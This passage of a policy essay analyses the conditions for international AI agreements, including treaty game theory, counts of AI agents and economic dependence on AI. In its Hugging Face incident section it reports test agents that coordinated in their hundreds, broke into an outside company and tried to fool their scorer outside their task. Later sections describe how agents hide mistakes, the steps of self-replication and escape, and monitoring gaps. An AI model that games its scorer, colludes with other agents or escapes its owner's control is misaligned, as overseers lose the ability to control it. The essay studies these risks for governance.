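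The larger μ is, the more a team's capability matters relative to skipping precautions. At μ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. At μ = 5, it helps only a fifth as much as that move.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 0.5, they give these probabilities of disaster:

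| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer.

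In this simplified model, teams choose once, all dislike each other equally, and cannot make agreements. It therefore measures how dangerous a race is without an agreement, not how hard an agreement is to reach. When extra teams increase the danger, this also makes an agreement more valuable.

Barnett suggests, as others do, that the United States and China exchange updates on their internal AI capabilities, to build trust and help each side see danger coming. In the table, moving from private to shared knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk at μ = 1 but raises it at μ = 5, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks. Rivals may therefore be better off exchanging evidence of compliance before they exchange details of their models' capabilities.

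### What changes when the game repeats

Governments in a treaty deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats now can lose the others' cooperation later. Suppose each of n players can cooperate in each round by giving up c, which gives every player, itself included, a benefit b. Assume that b < c, so no player gains by cooperating alone, and that nb > c, so all players gain if everyone cooperates.

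When everyone cooperates, each player gets nb − c per round. A player who defects while the others cooperate gets (n − 1)b once, and then nothing, because any defection ends cooperation for good. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. Cooperating forever is worth (nb − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals (nb − c)/(1 − δ). Cooperation lasts only if

(nb − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)b

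which rearranges to

δ ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b)

The numerator is what a player gains by cheating for one round. The denominator is what it receives from the others in a round when they cooperate. With c = 1, the minimum weight on the future is:

| Players | Each contribution gives everyone 0.75 | A fixed benefit of 1.5 is divided (b = 1.5/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

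In the first case, more players make cooperation easier to sustain. Each new player adds as much for everyone as the last one did, so a player who cheats has more to lose. Sharing warnings about software flaws is roughly like this, since one member's use of a warning doesn't reduce its value to the others. In the second case, full cooperation is worth 1.5 to each player however many there are, so each player's contribution matters less as the number grows. If ten developers each account for a tenth of some risk, a developer that holds back removes only a tenth of the risk but bears the full burden of doing so.

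Both columns assume that everyone sees a defection at once. If the others catch a persistent cheat with probability q in each round, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (c − b)/((c − b) + q(nb − c))

At q = 0.1, two players need a weight of 0.83 in either case. Ten players need 0.28 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. Poor detection lets a cheat benefit from the others' cooperation for longer, so only players who care a great deal about the distant future will resist cheating. Whether an agreement with many members is stable can therefore depend on how good inspection is.

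The formula accounts for the temptation to defect but not for accidents. Ten players might need to value the future at only 0.04 to keep cooperating, but if one mistake ends cooperation, a group of ten will make that mistake sooner than a group of two.

### The case that numbers need not hurt

Agreement can even be hardest when there are only two actors. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) considered states that want both to do well and to do better than others. Suppose two states strike a deal worth 1 to each, and each judges itself only against the average of all other states. If there are n states in total, each signatory's relative gain is 1 − 1/(n − 1). With two states the gain is zero, so neither has a reason to sign. With three it is 0.5, and with ten it is 0.89, because both signatories pull ahead of everyone else. Washington and Beijing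 are closer to the two-state case if each measures itself mainly against the other.

A large group can also act without all its members. Olson made an exception for groups in which one member gains enough to justify providing the shared benefit alone, and later theorists extended this to small subgroups. In the repeated game, k players gain from cooperating with each other if kb is greater than c. When each contribution gives everyone 0.75, two of the ten players are enough. When the ten divide a fixed benefit, seven are needed. The others can still benefit without contributing, but they can't prevent the agreement.

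In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied which treaties would last without an outside enforcer because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He concluded that few countries stay in when cooperation would achieve much more than countries would by themselves, and that treaties with many members tend to achieve little. But negotiators can write a treaty that changes what countries gain by joining, and in his later book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett treats the Montreal Protocol as the leading example.

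Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to reduce CFCs and related chemicals, which damage the ozone layer. It took effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to sign didn't risk acting alone. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries got extra time, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. The United States expected to gain even if it acted alone. A few companies made most of the chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

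In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The agreement survived partly because air samples revealed the violation, and partly because damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a few secret factories slowed the layer's recovery but didn't cancel other countries' reductions.

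### When one defector is enough

Restraint on AI can need much fuller participation to work. If one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it no longer helps that eight others kept theirs private. The MIRI Technical Governance Team likewise argues that a single reckless superintelligence project outside an agreement could nullify the sacrifices of every country inside it.

When an agreement benefits its parties only if everyone complies, the main obstacle is lack of trust rather than the temptation to cheat. Suppose that each party gives up 1 unit of benefit by complying and gets 1.5 units back only if everyone complies. A party that expects the others to comply has no reason to cheat, since cheating would destroy its own benefit. But if there are n parties and it thinks each of the others will comply with probability p, complying is worthwhile only when 1.5 × pⁿ⁻¹ is greater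 than 1. With two parties, p has to exceed 0.67. With ten, it has to exceed 0.96. If all ten put p at 0.95, none would comply, even though each would prefer the agreement to succeed. A party that thinks it could win the race safely is even harder to persuade.

The MIRI team proposes preventing outsiders from building the dangerous system. A coalition that controlled advanced chips, the plants that make them and cloud access could deny all three to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade. It could also offer members supervised use of its data centres and ban imports of AI services from countries that stay out.

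The team concedes that holdout countries would still cause problems. Members would have to monitor them, researchers could move there, and companies in member countries could secretly send work abroad. Continued research outside the agreement could also reduce the size of the computing cluster a dangerous project needs, though the team thinks a country with few chips would take many years to overcome its disadvantage. One of the team's precedents is less reassuring than the team suggests, because sanctions punished North Korea for leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but didn't stop it from building the bomb. The world has so far survived North Korea's bomb, but the team believes it wouldn't survive one misaligned superintelligence.

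### Two large states and coalitions of smaller ones

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the relevant computing power. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* puts their share of the world's supercomputing capacity at around 90%. Barnett considers an agreement centered on the two countries plausible for now, because each could bring in its allies. He thinks it would become harder if AI development spread to more countries, or if fewer countries aligned themselves with either power. Economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refused to comply, unless they had a lot of untracked hardware.

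Middle powers, countries with some international influence but much less than the United States or China, have started calling for international AI oversight without those two. In September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 leaders support it, none of them from the United States or China. The signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

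A French-led declaration followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. A day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each, because Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined and Sakana AI no longer appeared. But of the nine developers near the frontier in May, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking equipment, signed, but Taiwan and South Korea did not. The voluntary declaration commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating models. A law professor told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". So far the declaration resembles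 the broad but weak treaties that Scott Barrett's theory predicts.

A stronger coalition would need something that outsiders want. One proposed treaty among middle powers would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. They would then restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and the pressure to join would grow with each new member. The plan is weakest at the start, when the United States or China could threaten the members one at a time.

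Middle powers have finished a large agreement without a superpower before. *The Failure of Middle Power Concerts*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts how Japan, Australia and Canada took over negotiations on a Pacific trade pact after the United States withdrew. That pact could benefit its members without the Americans, but a training limit without the United States and China would leave most of the largest training runs untouched. In BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a policy adviser argues for building a coalition first because a Canadian prime minister acting alone would achieve nothing by calling for a pause.

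Some plans for middle powers would make agreement harder. The European Council on Foreign Relations wants them to pool their money to develop their own frontier AI, which could add another developer for any agreement to cover. Forethought, a research organisation, advises them to exploit America's need for their help against China, which would strengthen one side of the race.

### Which count to use

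An incident channel needs only two governments to start. Each additional member can contribute warnings that help everyone, as in the first column of the repeated game, and those warnings remain useful even if one member stays silent. Ten governments would need 45 separate lines to connect every pair, but only ten if they all used a common office. More members are therefore mostly an advantage, provided that Washington and Beijing don't have to wait for the others to join.

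Whether a testing standard works depends on how many developers near the frontier can't be compelled to take the tests. If nine companies make separate promises to take them, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, there is a 63% chance that all nine comply. If two governments make the same promise with the same odds, and can enforce it domestically, the chance is 90%. A standard can still make test results easier to compare if a few developers don't take part, but preventing every dangerous open-weight release requires all of them to participate.

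The total number of signatories matters little for a verified training limit. Scher and colleagues build their draft around the United States and China, and tracking new chips would also require the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Beyond those five, the limit depends on how many states, companies and possibly AI agents outside the agreement could carry out a forbidden training run. A single country with a large hidden cluster could defeat the limit, while a hundred countries without chips could stay out and do little harm. More outsiders will become capable of such a run as training methods improve, even if no country leaves the agreement.

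## Counting AI agents in economic roles

Almost every AI agent in use today has an owner who pays for its computing and can switch it off, so an agreement that binds the owners also covers their agents. But if millions of agents work for thousands of competing owners, inspectors will have far more to check, and more owners will lose money when an agreement restricts them. And if some agents become able to keep themselves running without an owner, an agreement that binds owners won't cover those agents.

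### The selection argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition will shape AI agents much as natural selection shapes living things. Selection needs three conditions, and none of them requires biology:

- Variation: agents differ in their models, instructions and tools, and so in how they behave.
- Copying: new agents resemble earlier ones, because developers build on models that sold well and users imitate set-ups that worked.
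- Differential success: some kinds of agent spread faster than others.

A company whose agents win more business can afford to run more of them, and its rivals will imitate it. The trait that won the business then becomes common, even if nobody wanted it for its own sake. Hendrycks expects many of these traits to be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines a selfish trait as one that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends anything. An AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to interpret would be selfish in this sense.

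If agents that hide their mistakes spread faster than honest ones, there could be a deadline for banning them. Suppose that 1% of agents hide their mistakes, and that because this makes them look more reliable, their numbers grow 10% faster each month than those of honest agents. The ratio of dishonest to honest agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 a month, so they are equally common after about ln(99) / ln(1.1) = 48 months. With a 50% advantage, it takes about 11 months. A ban on dishonest agents would affect few owners at the start, but half the market by the time the two kinds are equally common.

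One objection is that people choose which systems to copy. Farmers breed cattle for docility, and developers can likewise train models to be honest and withdraw those that aren't. Thousands of agents may also share one set of weights, so a developer can correct them all with a single update.

If developers and owners find and remove a fraction d of the dishonest agents each month, the ratio in the same calculation is multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − d) and falls once d exceeds about 9%. With the 50% advantage, they would have to remove more than a third each month. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether owners can see the unwanted trait, and partly about whether they would remove it at a loss while their competitors kept it. The objection is convincing for traits that annoy customers, but much weaker for traits that customers can't see or are happy to pay for, and for open-weight models,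 which no developer can withdraw.

### What to count

People don't agree on how to count AI agents, partly because they disagree about what an agent is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, combines elements of several definitions.

The most literal way to count AI agents is to count running instances. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, offers a rare figure, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports as about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The figure excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms and those used by its customers. Such counts can also change within hours. In July, for example, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments.

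Outsiders can instead look for traces that agents leave in their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributes 4.5% of public changes to software on the website GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That would take about 370,000 agents if each made one change a day, or about 3,700 if each made a hundred.

Counting products is easier, but one product may have ten users or ten million. Counting firms has the same weakness, because a company with fifty agents counts the same as one with fifty thousand. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share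 stayed at 22%.

For an agreement, it would be more useful to count accounts that can spend money, because an agent needs one to rent computing power. Visa and Mastercard both announced systems in 2025 that let agents make payments, so card networks could in principle count the agents that use these systems. A public registry could provide a similar count. Both methods would miss agents that use a person's ordinary account or a cryptocurrency wallet, and nobody would register an agent that had escaped its owner's control.

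The last unit is the share of tasks that agents do. Anthropic rated its own AI research on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint reports an earlier share of less than 1% in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports 1% in March. None of the work reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

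A share of tasks also doesn't translate directly into speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do by themselves, had better access than any previous outsider for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An Anthropic co-founder said METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

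*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that data on automated AI research depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies and outsiders could track regularly. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Auditors could check that share against accounts more easily than they could check a model's rating of Slack messages.

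### How many agents a stock of chips could run

If nobody can count agents directly, an analyst can at least estimate how many the chips could support. The calculation below uses the 16-chip cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a top open-weight model fills about 1,000 of them. The other 280 gigabytes can hold the agents' working text (the instructions, notes and results each agent needs for its task). A model built like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes of memory per token (a word or part of a word), so an agent with 100,000 tokens of working text takes 7 gigabytes, and the cluster can run 280 / 7 = 40 agents at once.

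Arithmetic speed isn't the limit. If each agent produces 50 tokens a second and each token takes about 7 × 10^10 operations, 40 agents use only about 1% of the cluster's maximum.

The table varies only the length of the working text. Its last column applies the same calculation to 660,000 H100s, assuming owners divided all of them into clusters of 16. The 660,000 figure is Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

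| Working text per agent | Memory per agent | Agents on 16 H100s | Agents on 660,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.7 GB | 400 | 16.5 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 7 GB | 40 | 1.65 million |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 70 GB | 4 | 165,000 |

One uncertain input therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 100, and other inputs are uncertain too. Large data centres keep fewer copies of the weights for each chip, so they could run perhaps four times as many agents. Agents waiting for a program to finish can be moved to cheaper memory, which raises the number again. Smaller models need less memory, and many of the smuggled chips have a different amount of memory from an H100.

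On the middle assumption, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need only about 12,000 H100s. Chips may still limit the total number of agents, because customer demand for computing is so high. In May 2026, a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

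OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep each one isolated. Many of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test. Some agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store, and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

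The incident shows that agents can organise in large numbers even when their developer has tried to keep them apart, and that they can recruit quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Some agents ran experiments whose results would help the others, even though doing so risked failing their own task.

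It is much weaker evidence about agents that work for competing owners. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and most of the rest were copies of another. They had similar tasks and the same goal, a passing score. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain part of their behaviour. Their willingness to take risks for each other does not refute Hendrycks either, because selection can favour helping identical copies.

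The agents' activity fell sharply once many of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. However, the agreed scope of METR's study excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

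METR also had to use AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those agents made errors that took a while to catch. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Another investigator, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

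The incident suggests that a count of agents can overstate the number of independent actors. The seven hundred attackers did more than one could have done, but nearly all of them had the same weights and so shared any fault in those weights. The number of different models in use may predict such failures better than the number of agents.

### Why capability matters more than number

Larger numbers of agents are harder to supervise. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. But an agreement becomes harder gradually as the number of agents grows, and owners can still switch their agents off. A government that wanted to stop an agent with no owner, however, would first have to find every copy.

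A better threshold is therefore the first agent that can pay for its own computing and persist without an owner. On the assumptions above, money would be a modest obstacle. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, a 16-chip cluster costs $40 an hour, or $1 for each of its 40 agents. The first agent would have to pay the full $40 an hour, about $29,000 a month, because even one agent needs the full set of weights. Stolen computing power would also work. In July, OpenAI's agents gained the use of a cloud system that another company's customer was renting.

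Tests of self-replication measure parts of this ability. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. But the models only had to copy files they could already reach, and they didn't have to pay for anything or hide.

RepliBench, which the UK's AISI published in April 2025, is more demanding. It tests obtaining resources, copying the weights out of a secure system, installing them on new machines and staying there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 when the tasks were in their hardest versions. Models did well at renting servers but badly at passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. AISI concluded that none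 of the five posed a credible threat of replicating by itself.

These results are old for this field, and newer models are much more capable. The tests also measure each step separately, so they don't show whether a model could complete the whole sequence, where a single failure may end the attempt. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of ten necessary steps and can't retry, it completes all ten only about 35% of the time. With retries, the chance could be far higher.

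A test that matched the threshold would run the whole sequence in a sealed copy of the internet. The agent would start with a small budget and no human help, and have to earn enough to pay for its servers for, say, three months while testers tried to find it and shut it down. One repeatable success would cross the threshold, since a single surviving agent could make more. Testers should include open-weight models, because an agent built on one can download its own weights, while an agent built on a closed model has to steal them.

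The trigger point should come earlier, perhaps when any model passes every step separately. Once such an agent has escaped, the remaining options are poor. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, and warns that even these might fail. He also notes that some self-copying agents could spread widely and do little harm, so the threshold matters most for models that are dangerous in other ways too.

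## Measuring how far economies depend on AI

Companies could switch off most of the AI in use today if governments ordered them to. But the more people and firms rely on it, the more damage such an order would do, and the less likely any government is to give it.

Dependence on AI is what people would lose without it. Usage figures don't measure this, though commentators often treat them as if they did. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day could go back to a cookbook, but a hospital that has dismissed its radiologists and relies on a model to read scans would be in serious trouble without the model. Dependence is also separate from the political influence of those who profit from AI, because a few rich companies could block an agreement even if their customers barely needed the product.

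### Freezing AI and withdrawing it

If governments freeze AI, people get no better models, but if governments withdraw it, people also lose the models they have. Barnett argues that a limit on training needs only a freeze, because companies could keep running existing models, and that this makes the limit less damaging both economically and politically.

Suppose AI is worth 100 units a year today and its value grows 40% a year if development continues. Under a freeze, it grows 15% a year because firms still find new uses for existing models. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that users have no substitute for AI and that AI does no harm.

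| | Now | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly value if development continues | 100 | 140 | 538 |
| Yearly value under a freeze | 100 | 115 | 201 |
| Yearly loss from a freeze | 0 | 25 | 337 |
| Yearly loss from withdrawal | 100 | 140 | 538 |

The freeze costs nothing at first, but after five years it costs nearly two-thirds as much as withdrawal. Most users would probably mind the freeze less than its cost suggests, because they would be missing improvements they had never had.

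A freeze could also become a withdrawal if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing or if somebody trained a dangerous model. A government that wants a training limit should therefore know what a freeze would cost and what would happen if the freeze weren't enough.

### How many people and firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. The new wording produced that jump, so the figures from before and after the change don't form a single trend.

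The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use, as measured by the broader question, stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May. By mid-October it was 24.6%. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated that about 41% of large firms (those with at least 250 employees) were using AI by October, up from about 30% in February. A year earlier, answers to the narrower question had suggested that large firms were starting to give up on AI.

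The wording changed again on 19 October, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the next survey, the share of firms answering yes fell to 24.2% and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. But among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Whether use fell or rose depends on how analysts treat the uncertain firms. The bureau hasn't explained the shift in answers, and the new name may not have caused it.

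*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with two much higher ones. Ramp, a financial technology company, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI somewhere. The Census figure is the best guide to ordinary American firms, because Ramp's covers only businesses in its own transaction data and over a third of McKinsey's respondents work at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

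OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (RTTNews, *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation*, 2026). It passed one billion users only in August (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). About one user in twelve pays, so most have not yet shown that they value the service enough to pay for it.

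Wide use can also be shallow. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that the share of British businesses with at least ten employees using AI rose from around 12% in late 2023 to around 35%, while the average number of AI technologies used by those businesses that used AI rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 American small businesses that had been through its training programme and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

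### What firms would lose

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If they are right, a freeze over that period would deprive their firms of only part of this gain, because existing models would provide the rest.

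These answers are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI were withdrawn. A firm can move its customer records into an AI system, gain no productivity, and still be unable to find anything if the system disappears. But when small businesses were asked directly in a US Chamber of Commerce survey, 75% of AI users said that limiting their access would hurt profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Since 66% of the businesses used AI, that is about half of all those surveyed. The Chamber lobbies for business, though, and a firm has little reason to say it would be fine with less of something useful.

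In 2025, the UK government surveyed five thousand businesses, and 52% rated AI as critical to their operations. Hersey (2025) reports in *AI is least critical technology for business operations, UK study says* that this was the lowest figure for any technology in the study. Managers filling in the survey may have taken "critical" to mean no more than "important".

Staff cuts are better evidence of dependence, because a firm that has dismissed the people who did the work can't easily return to the old method. In the Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, only 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their employment in the previous six months, and slightly more said it had increased it. Even if all the firms reporting a reduction used AI, they would be about one in nine AI users. ITPro's *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent* reports that 54% of 1,287 business leaders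 surveyed by BSI, the British standards body, said AI was helping to reduce headcount. But "helping to reduce" can include plans and unfilled vacancies, and the Census figures include many tiny firms with no employees to dismiss.

Firms could also lose the ability to work without AI even if they dismiss no one. In the BSI survey, 57% of leaders said AI had become the default where they would once have asked a colleague, and 49% worried that people starting their careers weren't developing the right skills.

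### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally ran a small experiment in withdrawing AI. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. In a statement that Willison quoted the next day, Anthropic said that it had received the order at 5:21 that afternoon and that its other models would keep working. The Executive Brief, a little-known site, adds in *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that new requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, while sessions already open ended in errors.

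Customers therefore went back to an older model instead of losing AI altogether, and they could also turn to other companies' models. They probably had little time to build anything around Fable 5, because Anthropic's safety documentation for it dates from 9 June, three days before the order. The losses would therefore be small, and good published estimates are hard to find. An analyst with Anthropic's records could compare customers who had switched to Fable 5 with similar ones who had stayed on Opus 4.8, and see which group completed less work in the days after the order.

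The suspension is more informative about enforcement. A single letter cut off every customer of a leading closed model, but it would not have stopped people from using an open-weight one.

Few companies seem ready to lose an AI provider. The IT services company Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives, and only 7% said their firms had a company-wide plan to keep operating through a change of AI provider, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026), a Russian trade report. Even a good plan of this kind would help only if other providers were still running. If governments withdrew AI everywhere, firms would need a way to work without it.

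### The people who have paid for growth

Users would lose little from a freeze at first, but investors have already paid for improvements that it would prevent. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that big technology companies would spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. JPMorgan Chase calculated that they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to make the spending worthwhile, 13 times their AI revenue at the time.

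Revenue has grown since then. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) say that OpenAI alone expects $105 billion in revenue in 2027, three times its 2026 figure, and is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026. A company that plans to triple its revenue in a year has a strong reason to oppose a freeze, even one that lets it keep serving all its current customers. Existing models could still earn more as they spread, so a freeze wouldn't necessarily ruin these investments, but nobody knows how much of the expected revenue depends on better models.

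Analysts also cite AI's share of economic growth or of stock-market value as a measure of its political weight. The share of growth is easy to overstate, because much data-centre spending goes on imported equipment, which national accounts subtract from output. Stock-market value may matter more to politicians, since a fall would affect voters' pensions.

Spending on lobbying is a more direct measure, but American lobbying reports give a firm's total spending without dividing it by issue, and they omit advertising and donations to campaign groups. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own models to persuade the public. He cites one case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked the company's critics. He considers company influence easier to reverse than society's dependence on AI, presumably because a government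 can limit lobbying faster than an economy can return to old ways of working.

### Why dependence might be hard to undo

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Collingridge doubted better forecasting would solve this dilemma, and advised people to keep technologies easy to change and to keep alternatives available.

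The dilemma makes control harder but not impossible. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs while refrigerators still depended on them, and the phase-out worked because manufacturers found substitutes. The best substitute for a new AI model is often last year's model, which is another reason a freeze is much easier to accept than withdrawal.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a more serious kind of dependence. It argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of these roles, these institutions will have less reason to listen to people, even if no AI ever disobeys anyone. Companies that profit could then use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would speed up the change. In this scenario, voters might want an agreement but no longer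 be able to get one, whereas in Collingridge's dilemma they can still demand one if they accept the expense.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in most democracies are very careful not to upset them, so a vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners rely on institutions that developed when governments needed most citizens to work. In the latest Census figures, 95.7% of American firms reported that AI had no effect on employment, so AI has hardly begun to reduce the need for workers.

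Using AI may not lead people to support it, either. Barnett accepts that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI. In a September poll of Americans by CNN and SSRS, 88% said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*. People can worry about a technology and still refuse to give it up, as many do with social media. But a freeze wouldn't require them to give anything up, so worried people may be more willing to support one.

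Job losses would make voters angrier at AI companies, but would also leave employers with fewer people who could do the work without AI. Large, sudden layoffs might therefore help the case for an agreement to freeze AI development, while making it almost unthinkable to withdraw AI already in use.

### Thresholds for dependence

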